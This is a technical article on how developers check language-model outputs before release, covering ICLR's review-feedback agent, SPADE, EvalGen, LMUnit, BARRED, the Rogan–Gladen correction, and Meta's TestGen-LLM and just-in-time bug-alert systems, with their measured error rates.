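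The team posted an AI review for every paper. It processed "a few papers" again because unusual graphics had caused trouble, but it does not report how many reviews o4-mini flagged or how many of the flags were right. The team did not show o4-mini the paper, so o4-mini could not judge whether a criticism was correct. The system retried up to five times, but only when a call to the model failed, for example because a server was overloaded. Those retries do not measure how often a finished review was bad.

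Biswas and colleagues ran a commercial tool that looks for invented references on 100 of the reviews, which contained 1,356 citations in total. It marked two citations as fake and eight as uncertain. The team looked up all ten and found that the works existed. The only error was a wrong venue in one citation. If the conference had withheld every review with a flagged citation, it could have lost up to ten of the 100 reviews to catch that one mistake. The team looked up only the flagged citations, so the check does not show how many errors the tool missed.

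ICLR has published less about its later tests. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* does not mention the feedback agent, so it is unclear whether the agent ran again. The conference did use an automatic checker to find invented references in submitted papers. ICLR describes the checker's false-positive rate as "significant" without giving a number, and mentions that the checker flagged references to real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated. Because a false alarm could have kept researchers out of the conference, at least three people looked at each flagged submission before any rejection.

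ICLR offered authors AI feedback on their papers before they submitted to its 2027 conference. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) announced in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that only a paper's authors would see the feedback. The same tool had already commented on about 4,500 papers for ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered a survey would use it again. Jayaram and colleagues also mention "some edge cases", mostly large PDFs that made the models fail, but don't report how many there were or whether those authors got their feedback.

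The main text of the arXiv trial describes no test of the feedback before it was sent and gives no count of withheld outputs. Its results show how much the effect of withholding feedback depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues analysed 31,020 papers. In the month after the emails were sent, authors posted 0.044 revisions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. If that difference held, withholding feedback on 829 papers would have meant about four fewer revisions, compared with up to 140 fewer updates at ICLR. The arXiv authors received an unexpected email one to five months after posting their papers, and some never opened it. ICLR's reviewers got their feedback soon after writing, usually while they could still change the review.

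## SPADE and EvalGen, which derive tests from developers' edits and grades

ICLR's developers devised their four tests themselves and checked each on at most five cases. Two research systems from 2024 make this work more systematic. SPADE derives tests from the edits a developer has made to a prompt, and EvalGen chooses tests by comparing their results with a person's grades.

### How SPADE turns prompt edits into tests

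Developers often respond to a bad output by adding an instruction to the prompt. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats each such edit as evidence of a requirement. In the paper's example, a streaming service uses a model to write notes recommending films to its users. The developer first asks for a concise note, later replaces this with a 100-word limit, and finally forbids any mention of the user's race or other sensitive attributes. Each of these instructions can become a test.

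To see what developers change, the team studied the prompt histories of 19 applications, each with three to 11 versions. The histories came from users of LangChain, a company that helps people build applications on language models. About a third of the changes concerned structure, such as the output format. The rest concerned content, such as what to include, what to leave out and what tone to use.

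SPADE gives each edit to GPT-4, which describes possible criteria in words and then writes Python functions to check them. Some functions are rule-based, and others are model-graded. For a vague criterion such as conciseness, GPT-4 can write several functions, such as a sentence limit, a word limit and a model-graded question.

Many of the resulting tests are redundant or wrong. The 14 versions of one prompt for summarising lectures yielded ten tests of whether the summary stated the lecture's central thesis. In a public prototype, GPT-4 turned the instruction to avoid unrelated ideas into code that searched for phrases such as "unrelated", which a rambling answer is unlikely to contain. A gate that required outputs to pass all the candidate tests would have rejected every good output, because each one failed at least one test when the team applied them all.

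### Choosing a set of tests

To choose among the candidates, SPADE needs a sample of outputs that a person has labelled good or bad. Let F′ be the chosen set of tests, and suppose a gate rejects any output that fails at least one of them. Two quantities describe the set:

Coverage(F′) = bad outputs rejected / all bad outputs

FFR(F′) = good outputs rejected / all good outputs

FFR stands for "false failure rate", which is the set's false-reject rate. Coverage is one minus its false-accept rate. SPADE looks for the smallest set that meets two limits:

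minimise |F′| subject to Coverage(F′) ≥ α and FFR(F′) ≤ τ

Here |F′| is the number of tests in the set, and the developer chooses α and τ. Shankar and colleagues used α = 0.6 and τ = 0.25 in their experiments, so a set had to catch at least 60% of bad outputs and reject at most 25% of good ones.

Suppose the film service has five bad notes and eight good ones, and three candidate tests. Test A counts words, test B asks a model whether the note mentions a sensitive attribute, and test C asks a model whether the note is concise. A and C catch the same two overlong notes, and B catches a different bad note. A and B each reject one good note, C rejects two, and these four good notes are all different.

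| Set | Bad notes caught (of 5) | Good notes rejected (of 8) | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | No |
| B | 1 | 1 | No |
| C | 2 | 2 | No |
| A and B | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| A and C | 2 | 3 | No |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | No |
| A, B and C | 3 | 4 | No |

SPADE would choose A and B. Each of the three tests rejects no more than 25% of good notes, so a developer who checked the tests one at a time would keep all three and lose half of the good notes.

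Three candidates give seven possible sets, but 50 give about a quadrillion. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, the cases were small enough for standard optimisation software to solve in about a second or less.

This version of SPADE drops any test for a fault that does not occur in the labelled sample. If every labelled note mentioned the film's genre, a test for the genre would catch nothing and would be left out of the smallest set. A second version therefore minimises |F′| + |G|, where G contains the rejected tests that might catch faults the chosen ones would miss. GPT-4 judges which tests make others redundant, and when the researchers checked its judgments, 82% were right on average.

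The team tried both versions on nine applications, with 15 to 106 candidate tests and roughly 75 labelled outputs each. They compared SPADE with a simple filter that keeps every test whose own false-reject rate is within the limit. Averaging their results over the nine applications gives:

| Method | Tests kept | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 26 | over 99% | 32% |
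| SPADE, smallest set | 2 | 75% | 12% |
| SPADE, allowing for unseen faults | 19 | 93% | 10% |

The simple filter exceeded the 25% limit in four of the nine applications. In one that suggested outfits, it kept 67 tests that together rejected 88% of good outputs. SPADE's 14% reduction in tests and 21% reduction in false failures, as given in the paper's summary, are percentage-point differences. The share of good outputs rejected fell from 32% to 10%, a drop of about two-thirds.

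These figures come from the same labelled outputs that SPADE used to choose the tests, so its error rates on new outputs are probably higher. This risk is greatest when the set of tests is very small. In an application that wrote emails to new customers, a single test caught all 55 bad emails and rejected none of the 43 good ones, because most of the bad emails failed to encourage the customer to contact the company. An email with this encouragement but the wrong price could still pass. The second version of SPADE kept 11 tests for the same application.

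### How EvalGen uses a person's grades

SPADE does not ask developers which criteria they care about. EvalGen, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe in *Who Validates the Validators?*, does. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt, and the developer edits the list and decides whether code or a model should check each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate tests per criterion. While it works, the developer grades sample outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate whose verdicts best match the grades, using this score:

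alignment = 2 × C × (1 − R) / (C + (1 − R))

C is the share of bad outputs that the test rejects, and R is the share of good outputs that it rejects. The score is low if either C or 1 − R is low. A test that rejects everything catches every bad output, but it scores zero because it also rejects every good one.

Each grade covers the whole output, so it is a noisy measure of any single criterion. If a developer marks a product description as bad because it contains a link, a word-count test that correctly passes the description appears to have missed a bad output. Several people who tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

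The researchers compared the two systems on 84 sets of notes extracted from doctor-patient conversations and on 100 product descriptions. They graded all the outputs themselves. They gave SPADE every grade, and gave EvalGen 16 grades per task along with criteria they had chosen.

| | Tests | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical notes, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
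| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better with fewer tests, but neither system's tests would have made a good gate. A gate using EvalGen's tests would have withheld about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions and posted about 13 of the 49 bad ones. Bad descriptions would have made up 30% of those posted, compared with 49% without a gate. On the medical notes, the share of bad notes would have fallen only from 32% to about 26%.

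### Criteria that change during grading

The team also asked nine practitioners to build tests with EvalGen for an application that picks out well-known people, companies and other entities in tweets. Each had up to 40 minutes. When asked whether the tests matched their grades, they gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7.

Grading led many participants to change their criteria. Two began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some went back to change earlier grades. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift".

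Two people could also interpret the same criterion differently. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Both received the same test, which checked the output for a hash sign and so suited only the second participant.

Drift undermines a fixed set of test cases, since each case pairs an output with the verdict the developer considered right. If the developer's view changes, a test can score perfectly on the old cases while enforcing a requirement that nobody holds any more. A team can guard against this by recording the reason for each verdict and regrading the affected cases when a criterion changes. It should also add cases from live use, because a new model or prompt can bring new kinds of mistake, and it still needs fresh outputs to measure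 error rates. Some criteria, such as a hard limit of 100 words, will rarely need reinterpreting and so need less attention.

The study was small and short, and most participants worked on a task the researchers supplied, so some of the drift may have come from learning the task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) looked for drift over a longer period by collecting human ratings of research ideas in two waves, using a set of control ideas to separate changes in the raters' standards from changes in the ideas. An automatic judge fitted to the first wave would keep applying that wave's standards.

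Revising a grade doesn't always improve it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded model outputs over several rounds relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. They also merged separate criteria into a few general impressions, and they still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task.

### Tests written as questions

Replacing a general verdict with specific questions can make grading steadier. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, call such questions natural-language unit tests. For an answer about medical records, one test might be whether it explains how shared technical standards help hospitals exchange data. The team, mostly at Contextual AI, trained a model, also called LMUnit, to score answers against such tests. They also found that human raters agreed more often when they judged answers against explicit tests than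 when they chose the better of two answers.

On the company's own set of human-labelled tests, the larger version of LMUnit was correct 94% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o and 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On InfoBench, a public benchmark of whether answers follow instructions, LMUnit scored 89% and GPT-4o 93%. The company's tests may resemble LMUnit's training data more closely than InfoBench does.

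Sixteen researchers and engineers used LMUnit for a day or two alongside their usual model judges. On average, they identified 7.4 kinds of error with LMUnit and 3.2 with the other judges. This suggests that specific questions help developers find errors, though the study did not measure how often the tests rejected good answers.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also compared general questions that apply to every answer with questions that a model writes for each request. The general questions predicted human preferences better. They also suit a gate better because a developer can collect test cases for a question that stays the same, whereas a question written for a single request is used before anyone has measured its errors.

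### Test cases that models argue over

Human labels are expensive, so some developers have models write the labelled examples. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), from the company Plurai, describes one method, which starts from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, lists the ways cases can vary, then writes a borderline case for a chosen verdict. A model acting as an "advocate" argues for that verdict before two judges, also models, for up to two rounds. If both judges agree with the verdict, the case goes into the collection. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini rewrites the case in response to their objections, and the system discards it after too many failures.

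Mazza and Levi used 1,000 such cases per policy to train small models as tests. They then measured accuracy on human-labelled cases for four policies, which included never revealing employees' locations and detecting health advice:

| | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
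| GPT-5-mini, given the policy | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

The small trained model matched or beat the larger one that had helped create its training data. In a separate comparison, accuracy on human-labelled cases was 85% with the debate, 58% without any checking, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases.

Synthetic cases are less reliable for measuring a test than for training one. The trained model was 99% accurate at detecting health advice on synthetic cases that a person had checked, but 89% accurate on human-labelled cases, so measuring it only on the synthetic cases would have understated its error rate. Neither figure separates false accepts from false rejects.

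The debate may make the cases easier. In one example, a customer asks whether adding bets raises a payout, whether adding bets lowers it, and whether removing bets lowers it. The judges could not agree on whether the customer was repeating one question, so the model replaced one of the three with a question about something else. The new case was clear, but the original remained undecided, and a live system could still meet it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that agreement among model judges is not enough to validate them, because shared preferences, such as fluency over accuracy, can grow stronger when models check each other. It recommends comparing the judges' verdicts with people's or with the facts of the task.

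### How often model judges agree with people

Agreement can be high when the question is narrow. *ConvoDrift* (2026), which presents a dataset about changes of tone in conversations, compared the verdicts of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the majority verdict of human labellers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 on whether the tone had changed and 0.93 on the direction of the change.

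Broader criteria give less consistent results. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how consistently judges score the same material, on a scale where 1 is best. On one dataset, reliability ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. More detailed instructions made the verdicts less sensitive to prompt wording. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a judge can be consistently wrong, but the differences between criteria show that developers should validate each one separately.

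### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share of good outputs, θ, from the pass rate p. With a for the share of good outputs that pass and b for the share of bad ones that pass, it is

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) supplies realistic error rates. Its researchers used a model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. Compared with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted three of 94 dissimilar ones, so a = 0.871 and b = 0.032. Suppose a reliability test with the same error rates passes 80% of a very large batch of outputs. The estimate is

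θ = (0.80 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032) = 0.915

So about 915 of every 1,000 outputs are good, although only 800 pass. The gate posts those 800, about three of which are bad, and withholds the other 200, of which 82 are bad and about 118 are good.

The estimate is uncertain because a and b come from only 164 labelled cases. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 100%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 70 good cases, and for a test like this one their method would involve labelling about eight good cases for each bad one. That ratio would suit a team that only wants to know θ. But a gate's developer also needs the false-accept rate, and only about 18 of the 164 cases would then be bad, too few to measure that rate well.

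A person could instead label 164 randomly chosen outputs and count the good ones. In this example, that would estimate θ to within about four percentage points, which is more precise than the correction. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to be the more precise method. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time. They tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

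The correction lets a team reuse the labelled cases. If next month's model writes more bad outputs, the same a and b still give the right answer, as long as the test treats good and bad outputs as it did before. Lee and colleagues show that several other methods become biased when the share of good outputs changes. The correction fails if the new model makes a different kind of mistake that the test catches less often.

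The result also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that a − b is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If a test passes 60% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the pass rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. If the developers have changed their criteria since they labelled the cases, the formula estimates the share of outputs that meet the old criteria.

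## Filtering generated code by running it in Meta's TestGen-LLM

A gate can check much of the code a language model writes by running it, without needing a second model to judge it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using such a gate in late 2023 in TestGen-LLM, a system that writes unit tests for the code of Meta's apps. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*. They call the gate's checks "filters" because the model's outputs are themselves tests.

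Meta's engineers group the unit tests for one component of an app into a test class. TestGen-LLM shows a model an existing test class, usually with the code it checks, and asks for an extended version that covers missed cases. Each new unit test must then get through four filters, all of them rule-based:

1. It must build, which means that the compiler can turn it into a working program. A test that calls a function that does not exist fails here.
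2. It must pass the first time the system runs it.
3. It must pass on every one of five runs.
4. It must run at least one line of code that no existing test runs. Engineers call the share of lines that tests run "line coverage".

The system sends each test that passes the filters to an engineer, who decides whether to add it to Meta's code. An early version checked only whether the test class as a whole had improved, and one of its recommendations contained four nearly identical tests. After engineers asked for guarantees on each test, the team changed the filters to check tests one at a time, so a bad test no longer affects the others. At ICLR, one bad item could hold back a whole list.

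### How much each filter removed

Before wider use, the team tried two models and four prompts on 86 test classes from Reels and Stories, two Instagram products. The results combine the second and third filters:

| Filter | Classes with a surviving test | Share of classes left by the previous filter |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 75% | 75% |
| Passes all five runs | 57% | 76% |
| Adds line coverage | 25% | 44% |

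The paper's abstract presents these as percentages of test cases (individual unit tests), but its results section defines them as percentages of test classes with at least one surviving unit test. If a model writes ten tests for a class and only one builds, the class still counts towards the 75%. Only about 4% of individual attempts succeeded. At that rate, seven independent attempts would give a class about a 25% chance of at least one success.

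The coverage filter had the largest effect. For more than half of the classes with a reliable new test, none of those tests covered a new line of code. The tests worked, but the coverage results gave no evidence that they added anything.

### What five runs can detect

Engineers call a unit test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Flaky tests waste time because a failure no longer means that something is broken. If a test passes any one run with probability q, and the runs are independent, it passes all n runs with probability

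qⁿ

A test that passes 90% of the time therefore survives five runs with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. More runs catch more flaky tests:

| Chance of passing one run | Survives 5 runs | Survives 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% | almost never |

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) reports that about 170 reruns are needed for 95% confidence that a test is not flaky, leaving aside tests whose results depend on the order in which they run. Five runs can still be enough for a filter if few of the candidate tests are flaky. For *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), Berndt, Bach and colleagues used Meta's method to write tests for four database systems and ran each test 30 times. For the two systems with tests in C++, they found 16 flaky tests among about 4,560 that passed. If each of the 16 passed 90% of its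 runs, a five-run filter would let through nine or ten of them, about 0.2% of the passing tests.

The share of flaky tests also depends on what the model is shown. Berndt and colleagues added a line to existing tests that made them fail at random half the time. The models copied it into two-thirds of their new tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database, and half of those for MySQL, an open-source one. Running each test five times would catch about 97% of those with one such line.

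Runs are not always independent. All 13 flaky tests in MySQL's own collection interfered with their next run, for example by leaving a counter at the wrong value. A second run exposes that fault more reliably than the formula suggests. But repeated runs at noon won't expose a test that fails only around midnight.

Repetition also causes false rejects. If a fault in the testing machines makes 1% of runs fail, about 5% of sound tests will fail at least one of five runs. Meta's figures don't show how often this happened. They also don't show how many of the rejected tests were flaky because, as Berndt and colleagues point out, the tests that failed to pass reliably include those that failed every time.

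### Engineers rejected some tests that passed every filter

Meta used the system at three "test-a-thons", events at which engineers concentrate on testing:

| Event in 2023 | Tests recommended | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November | 17 | 16 |
| Instagram, December | 42 | 36 |
| Facebook, December | 280 | 144 |
| Total | 339 | 196 |

Alshahwan and colleagues report that engineers accepted 73% of the tests TestGen-LLM recommended. That figure matches the counts if it excludes 72 of the Facebook tests, 61 that engineers never reviewed and 11 that the team withdrew. Engineers accepted 58% of all 339 recommended tests. The Facebook event was the most realistic trial, because the engineers had no preparation and the team did not look at the tests first. Engineers at that event accepted 69% of the tests they reviewed.

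According to the paper's abstract, the system improved 11.5% of the test classes to which Meta applied it. The counts in the text, 196 of 1,979, give 9.9%. Since 196 is also the number of accepted tests, the team probably counted a class as improved only if an engineer had accepted a new test for it. If so, the 9.9% already excludes rejected tests, and multiplying it by the 73% acceptance rate would count the rejections twice.

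At the two Instagram events, engineers rejected five tests. Two had no assertion, the line that states the expected result. Without one, a test can run hundreds of lines of code and pass the coverage filter, but it will fail only if the code crashes. Another two checked several things at once, which makes a failure harder to trace, and one checked a function too simple to need a test. A rule that looked for an assertion would have been easy to add, but deciding whether a function is worth testing takes more judgment, and Meta left that to the engineers.

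### A failing test may have found a bug

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but its code mistakenly requires more than 50. A model guesses the intended rule and writes a test that expects free delivery at exactly 50 euros. The test fails because of the bug in the code. If the shop's rule really were "more than 50", the same test would fail because the model had guessed wrong.

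A test fails in the same way whether its assertion is wrong or the code has a bug. Telling the two apart requires a test oracle, which is a source of answers about what the code is supposed to do. Meta's team had no automatic oracle and thought a wrong assertion was more likely, so the gate discards every test that fails. A test that must pass on today's code can catch only mistakes that programmers make later, a limitation that Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call the "Regression Only Trap" in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*.

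The gate can also accept a test that passes only because of a bug. If the model reads the shop's faulty code and writes a test that expects a delivery charge at 50 euros, the test will pass. When a programmer corrects the code, the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, measured both problems in CoverAgent, an open-source tool modelled on TestGen-LLM. They ran it on 287 student programs known to contain bugs. It discarded 1,766 failing tests, of which 470 (27%) passed on a correct version of the program and so had exposed the bug. For 171 programs, the final test suite passed on the buggy version and failed on the correct one.

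Those rates would be much lower for code that mostly works. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, examined 13,001 tests that a later Meta system had generated and that failed on a proposed code change. A test that fails because the change broke something should pass on the version before the change, but only 29 (0.2%) did. Some of those 29 may have failed because the programmer changed the code's behaviour on purpose. The comparison also misses older bugs, which make a test fail on both versions. Even so, it suggests that Meta lost few warnings about new bugs by discarding failing tests, and that an engineer who read them all would mostly have found mistakes in the tests.

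### Why Meta could afford to reject 96% of attempts

Over the two months that included the three events, the system made 32,531 attempts to write a unit test, and 1,321 (4%) passed every filter. Engineers added 196 tests to Meta's code, about one for every 166 attempts.

The ICLR system could not have worked this way, because each list of feedback was for one particular reviewer, who got nothing if it failed. No engineer at Meta was waiting for a particular unit test. If every attempt for a class failed, the engineers still had their existing tests, and the system could try another class. Rejecting a good test wasted some computing time, while accepting a bad one wasted an engineer's attention, so it made sense to filter strictly even if many good tests were lost.

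Unit tests also run quickly, and the system has time to run them. Harman and colleagues estimate that a proposed code change typically waits about eight hours before a person looks at it. They add that a new test cannot reduce what the existing tests catch, as long as no test depends on another. A new test can still waste engineers' time if it is flaky or wrong.

If a stricter filter rejected half of the good tests, the system would need twice as many attempts for each good test it accepted, but engineers would have no more tests to review. Extra attempts help only if they produce new tests, and Meta's models often wrote the same test again under a different name. One likely reason is that the team usually set the temperature to zero, and lower temperatures make a model's answers vary less.

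The deployment figures also suggest that repeated attempts on the same class were far from independent. The system made about 16 attempts per class. If each had an independent 4% chance of success, about half of the classes would have had a passing test, but the 339 recommended tests could have come from at most 17% of them. Some classes were probably much easier to extend than others.

Using several models and prompts produced a wider variety of tests. In the trial on 86 classes, one model produced a useful test for 15% of them and the other for 19%, but together they did so for 25%. With the better model, each of the four prompts produced at least one test that the other three did not. One prompt gave the model only the existing tests, without the code they checked. The team could combine candidates from every model and prompt because every candidate had to pass the same filters.

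### What Meta changed later

Engineers want unit tests to catch faults, and line coverage was only a proxy for that. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, ACH, in which Meta replaced the coverage filter. A model first plants a fault in a copy of the code, such as one that could show a message to the wrong people (Meta, *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance*, 2025). A slightly modified TestGen-LLM then writes a unit test that must pass reliably on the real code and fail on the faulty copy. A test with no assertion would usually pass on both, so this filter rejects it.

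ACH produced 571 such tests, and 277 of them (49%) added no line coverage. The old filter would have rejected these, although each caught a planted fault that no existing test did. Foster and colleagues found that tests written by the original TestGen-LLM caught 2.4% of the planted faults, compared with 15% for ACH. Choosing tests by coverage is even less reliable when the code is already wrong. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) reports that coverage measured on buggy code is a weak indicator of whether the tests will find the bug, partly because models write tests that assert the faulty behaviour.

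The better filter did not raise the acceptance rate. Engineers accepted 140 of 191 ACH tests, again 73%. But the rate was 90% among Messenger engineers and 56% among WhatsApp engineers, although the WhatsApp group considered slightly more of its tests relevant to privacy, the subject of the trial. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams may have different habits. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the tests, and the 27% of tests not accepted is only a rough guide to how many bad tests passed the filter.

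By January 2026, Meta had been running and updating TestGen-LLM for two years, according to Becker and colleagues. Meta has built a separate system that looks for failing tests and uses them to warn engineers about possible bugs in new code.

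## Rules and model judges together in Meta's bug alerts

TestGen-LLM keeps only unit tests that pass on the current code, so it cannot reveal a bug already in that code. In January 2026, Becker and colleagues reported on a Meta system that writes tests when an engineer proposes a code change and looks for any that pass on the old version but fail on the new one. Harman and colleagues had earlier named these "just-in-time" catching tests, because they should catch a bug just before the change goes live.

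The engineer usually doesn't see the test. The system posts or withholds an alert, a short message describing how the program's behaviour has changed. A false accept is an alert sent when there is no bug, and a false reject is a real bug that the system sends no alert about.

In the earlier example, a shop offers free delivery from 50 euros. If a programmer raises the limit to 60 euros on purpose, a test that expects free delivery at 50 euros fails although nothing is wrong. If the programmer accidentally writes "more than 50" while tidying the code, the same test fails because of a bug. Running a test can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether anyone intended the change. Meta's system therefore needs a further check before it alerts an engineer.

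### Where the candidates come from

The system runs overnight on spare computing capacity and covers the previous day's riskiest changes, as rated by a separate model. It has used two methods since September 2025. The "dodgy diff" method ("diff" is Meta's term for a proposed change) treats the change as if it were a bug and writes tests that distinguish the new version from the old one. The "intent-aware" method has a model infer what the engineer was trying to do and list what could go wrong. The system plants each of those faults in the old version, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the real change.

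Becker and colleagues compared these methods with Meta's older test generators. A candidate here is a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one:

| Source of tests | Tests | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests that ACH would have discarded | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| TestGen-LLM, no coverage filter | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| TestGen-LLM, with coverage filter | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% |
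| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |
| Total | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% |

Only 2,432 of the 22,126 tests came from the two new methods, and 3.8% of those tests were candidates. That is about four times the rate for tests that had to add coverage or catch a planted fault, but less than twice the rate for TestGen-LLM without its coverage filter. The comparison counts candidates, most of which are false alarms. InfoQ's headline, *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026), is wrong because nobody measured how many more bugs the new methods found.

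### RubFake's patterns

Meta's rule-based test is called RubFake, short for "Rule Based False-positive Killing Environment". It searches the code change, the generated test and the log of the test run for 14 patterns that suggest a false alarm and nine that suggest a bug. These are some of them:

| Pattern | Suggests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the tests broke down | False alarm | The fault lies in the infrastructure |
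| The test requires the code to call a function a certain number of times | False alarm | An engineer can reorganise the steps without changing the result |
| The new code raises a "not implemented" error | False alarm | The engineer has almost certainly left that part for later |
| A value switches from true to false | Bug | The switch is suspicious unless the change gives a reason for it |
| Behaviour changes during a refactoring | Bug | Refactoring reorganises code and should leave its behaviour alone |

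Two engineers, and later four, developed the rules by reading 600 candidates in October and November 2025 and checking each other's assessments. They first noted what false alarms had in common, then the signs that had made them suspect a real bug. A strong false-alarm pattern practically eliminates a candidate, while a bug pattern only moves it up the ranking.

A rule can establish for certain that a pattern is present, but what the pattern implies is less certain. For example, an engineer might describe a change as a refactoring but also fix a small fault on purpose. RubFake would then detect a change in behaviour that a refactoring should not cause, and treat the fix as a likely bug.

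### Two scores from language models

The model judges receive the test, its result with the error message and a trace of the run, the code change, and a language model's summary of what the engineer intended. In the first version of the system, that summary was based only on the code and the change's title and description, not on emails or discussions between engineers. If the summary is wrong, all the judges receive the same mistaken information.

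The system derives two scores from their answers, each running from −1 for a very likely false alarm to 1 for a very likely bug. For one score, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answers yes or no to whether the failure is unexpected. A language model computes a probability for each word it could write next, and the system turns the probability of the answer's first word into a score, so a confident "Yes" scores close to 1 and a confident "No" close to −1. The team used Llama because they could not get these probabilities from the other models.

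For the other score, several models, including Llama, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rate the likelihood that the failure is unexpected as High, Medium or Low. The system converts the ratings to 1, 0 and −1 and takes the median. Becker and colleagues preferred the median to an average because the step from Low to Medium may not equal the step from Medium to High.

The median also limits the influence of one erratic judge. If three judges return High, Low and Low, the score is −1. But two judges can also outvote a third when only the third detects a bug. Each judge writes a short explanation of its rating, and the system shows reviewers all the explanations separately, so a reviewer who reads the candidate can still see the minority explanation.

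Meta (2026) describes a process that applies the rules and model judges after the tests run and before the engineer receives a report. During the trial, a team member also read the promising candidates and decided whether to contact anyone. Becker and colleagues hope eventually to find a score above which the system can send alerts on its own.

### Do the rules and the judges complement each other?

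Becker and colleagues expected rules and models to have different weaknesses. A rule can account for the purpose of a change only through the patterns its programmer foresaw. A model can consider the purpose itself, but its verdict is harder to verify.

RubFake and the models agreed about as often as chance would predict on 531 candidates. For false alarms, Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, was −0.07 between RubFake and each of the two model scores. For likely bugs, it was −0.00 and −0.02. The two model scores agreed slightly better with each other, at 0.20 for false alarms and 0.12 for bugs.

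Assessors that notice different things can agree this little, but so can assessors that guess. To decide between these explanations, the team compared changes that engineers had accepted with changes that they had abandoned, reverted or marked for revision. More of the rejected changes should contain bugs. Combining the figures in the paper's appendix gives these rates:

| Verdict on the candidate | Accepted changes | Other changes |
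|---|---|---|
| RubFake: likely bug | 8% | 16% |
| Llama's yes or no: likely bug | 43% | 57% |
| Median rating: likely bug | 9% | 22% |
| RubFake: likely false alarm | 54% | 53% |
| Llama's yes or no: likely false alarm | 57% | 43% |
| Median rating: likely false alarm | 77% | 62% |

All three scores pointed to bugs more often in changes that engineers had not accepted, so they probably carry some information. Since they also rarely agree, Becker and colleagues conclude that they are complementary and should be combined when making a decision.

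The evidence for RubFake's false-alarm rules is weaker, because they matched equally often in both groups. This comparison can't confirm the rules, but it doesn't show that they are useless either, since a problem such as a breakdown of the test runner has nothing to do with whether the change is good. Acceptance is also only a rough guide to correctness, because most of the unaccepted changes had been abandoned by their authors, perhaps for reasons unrelated to bugs.

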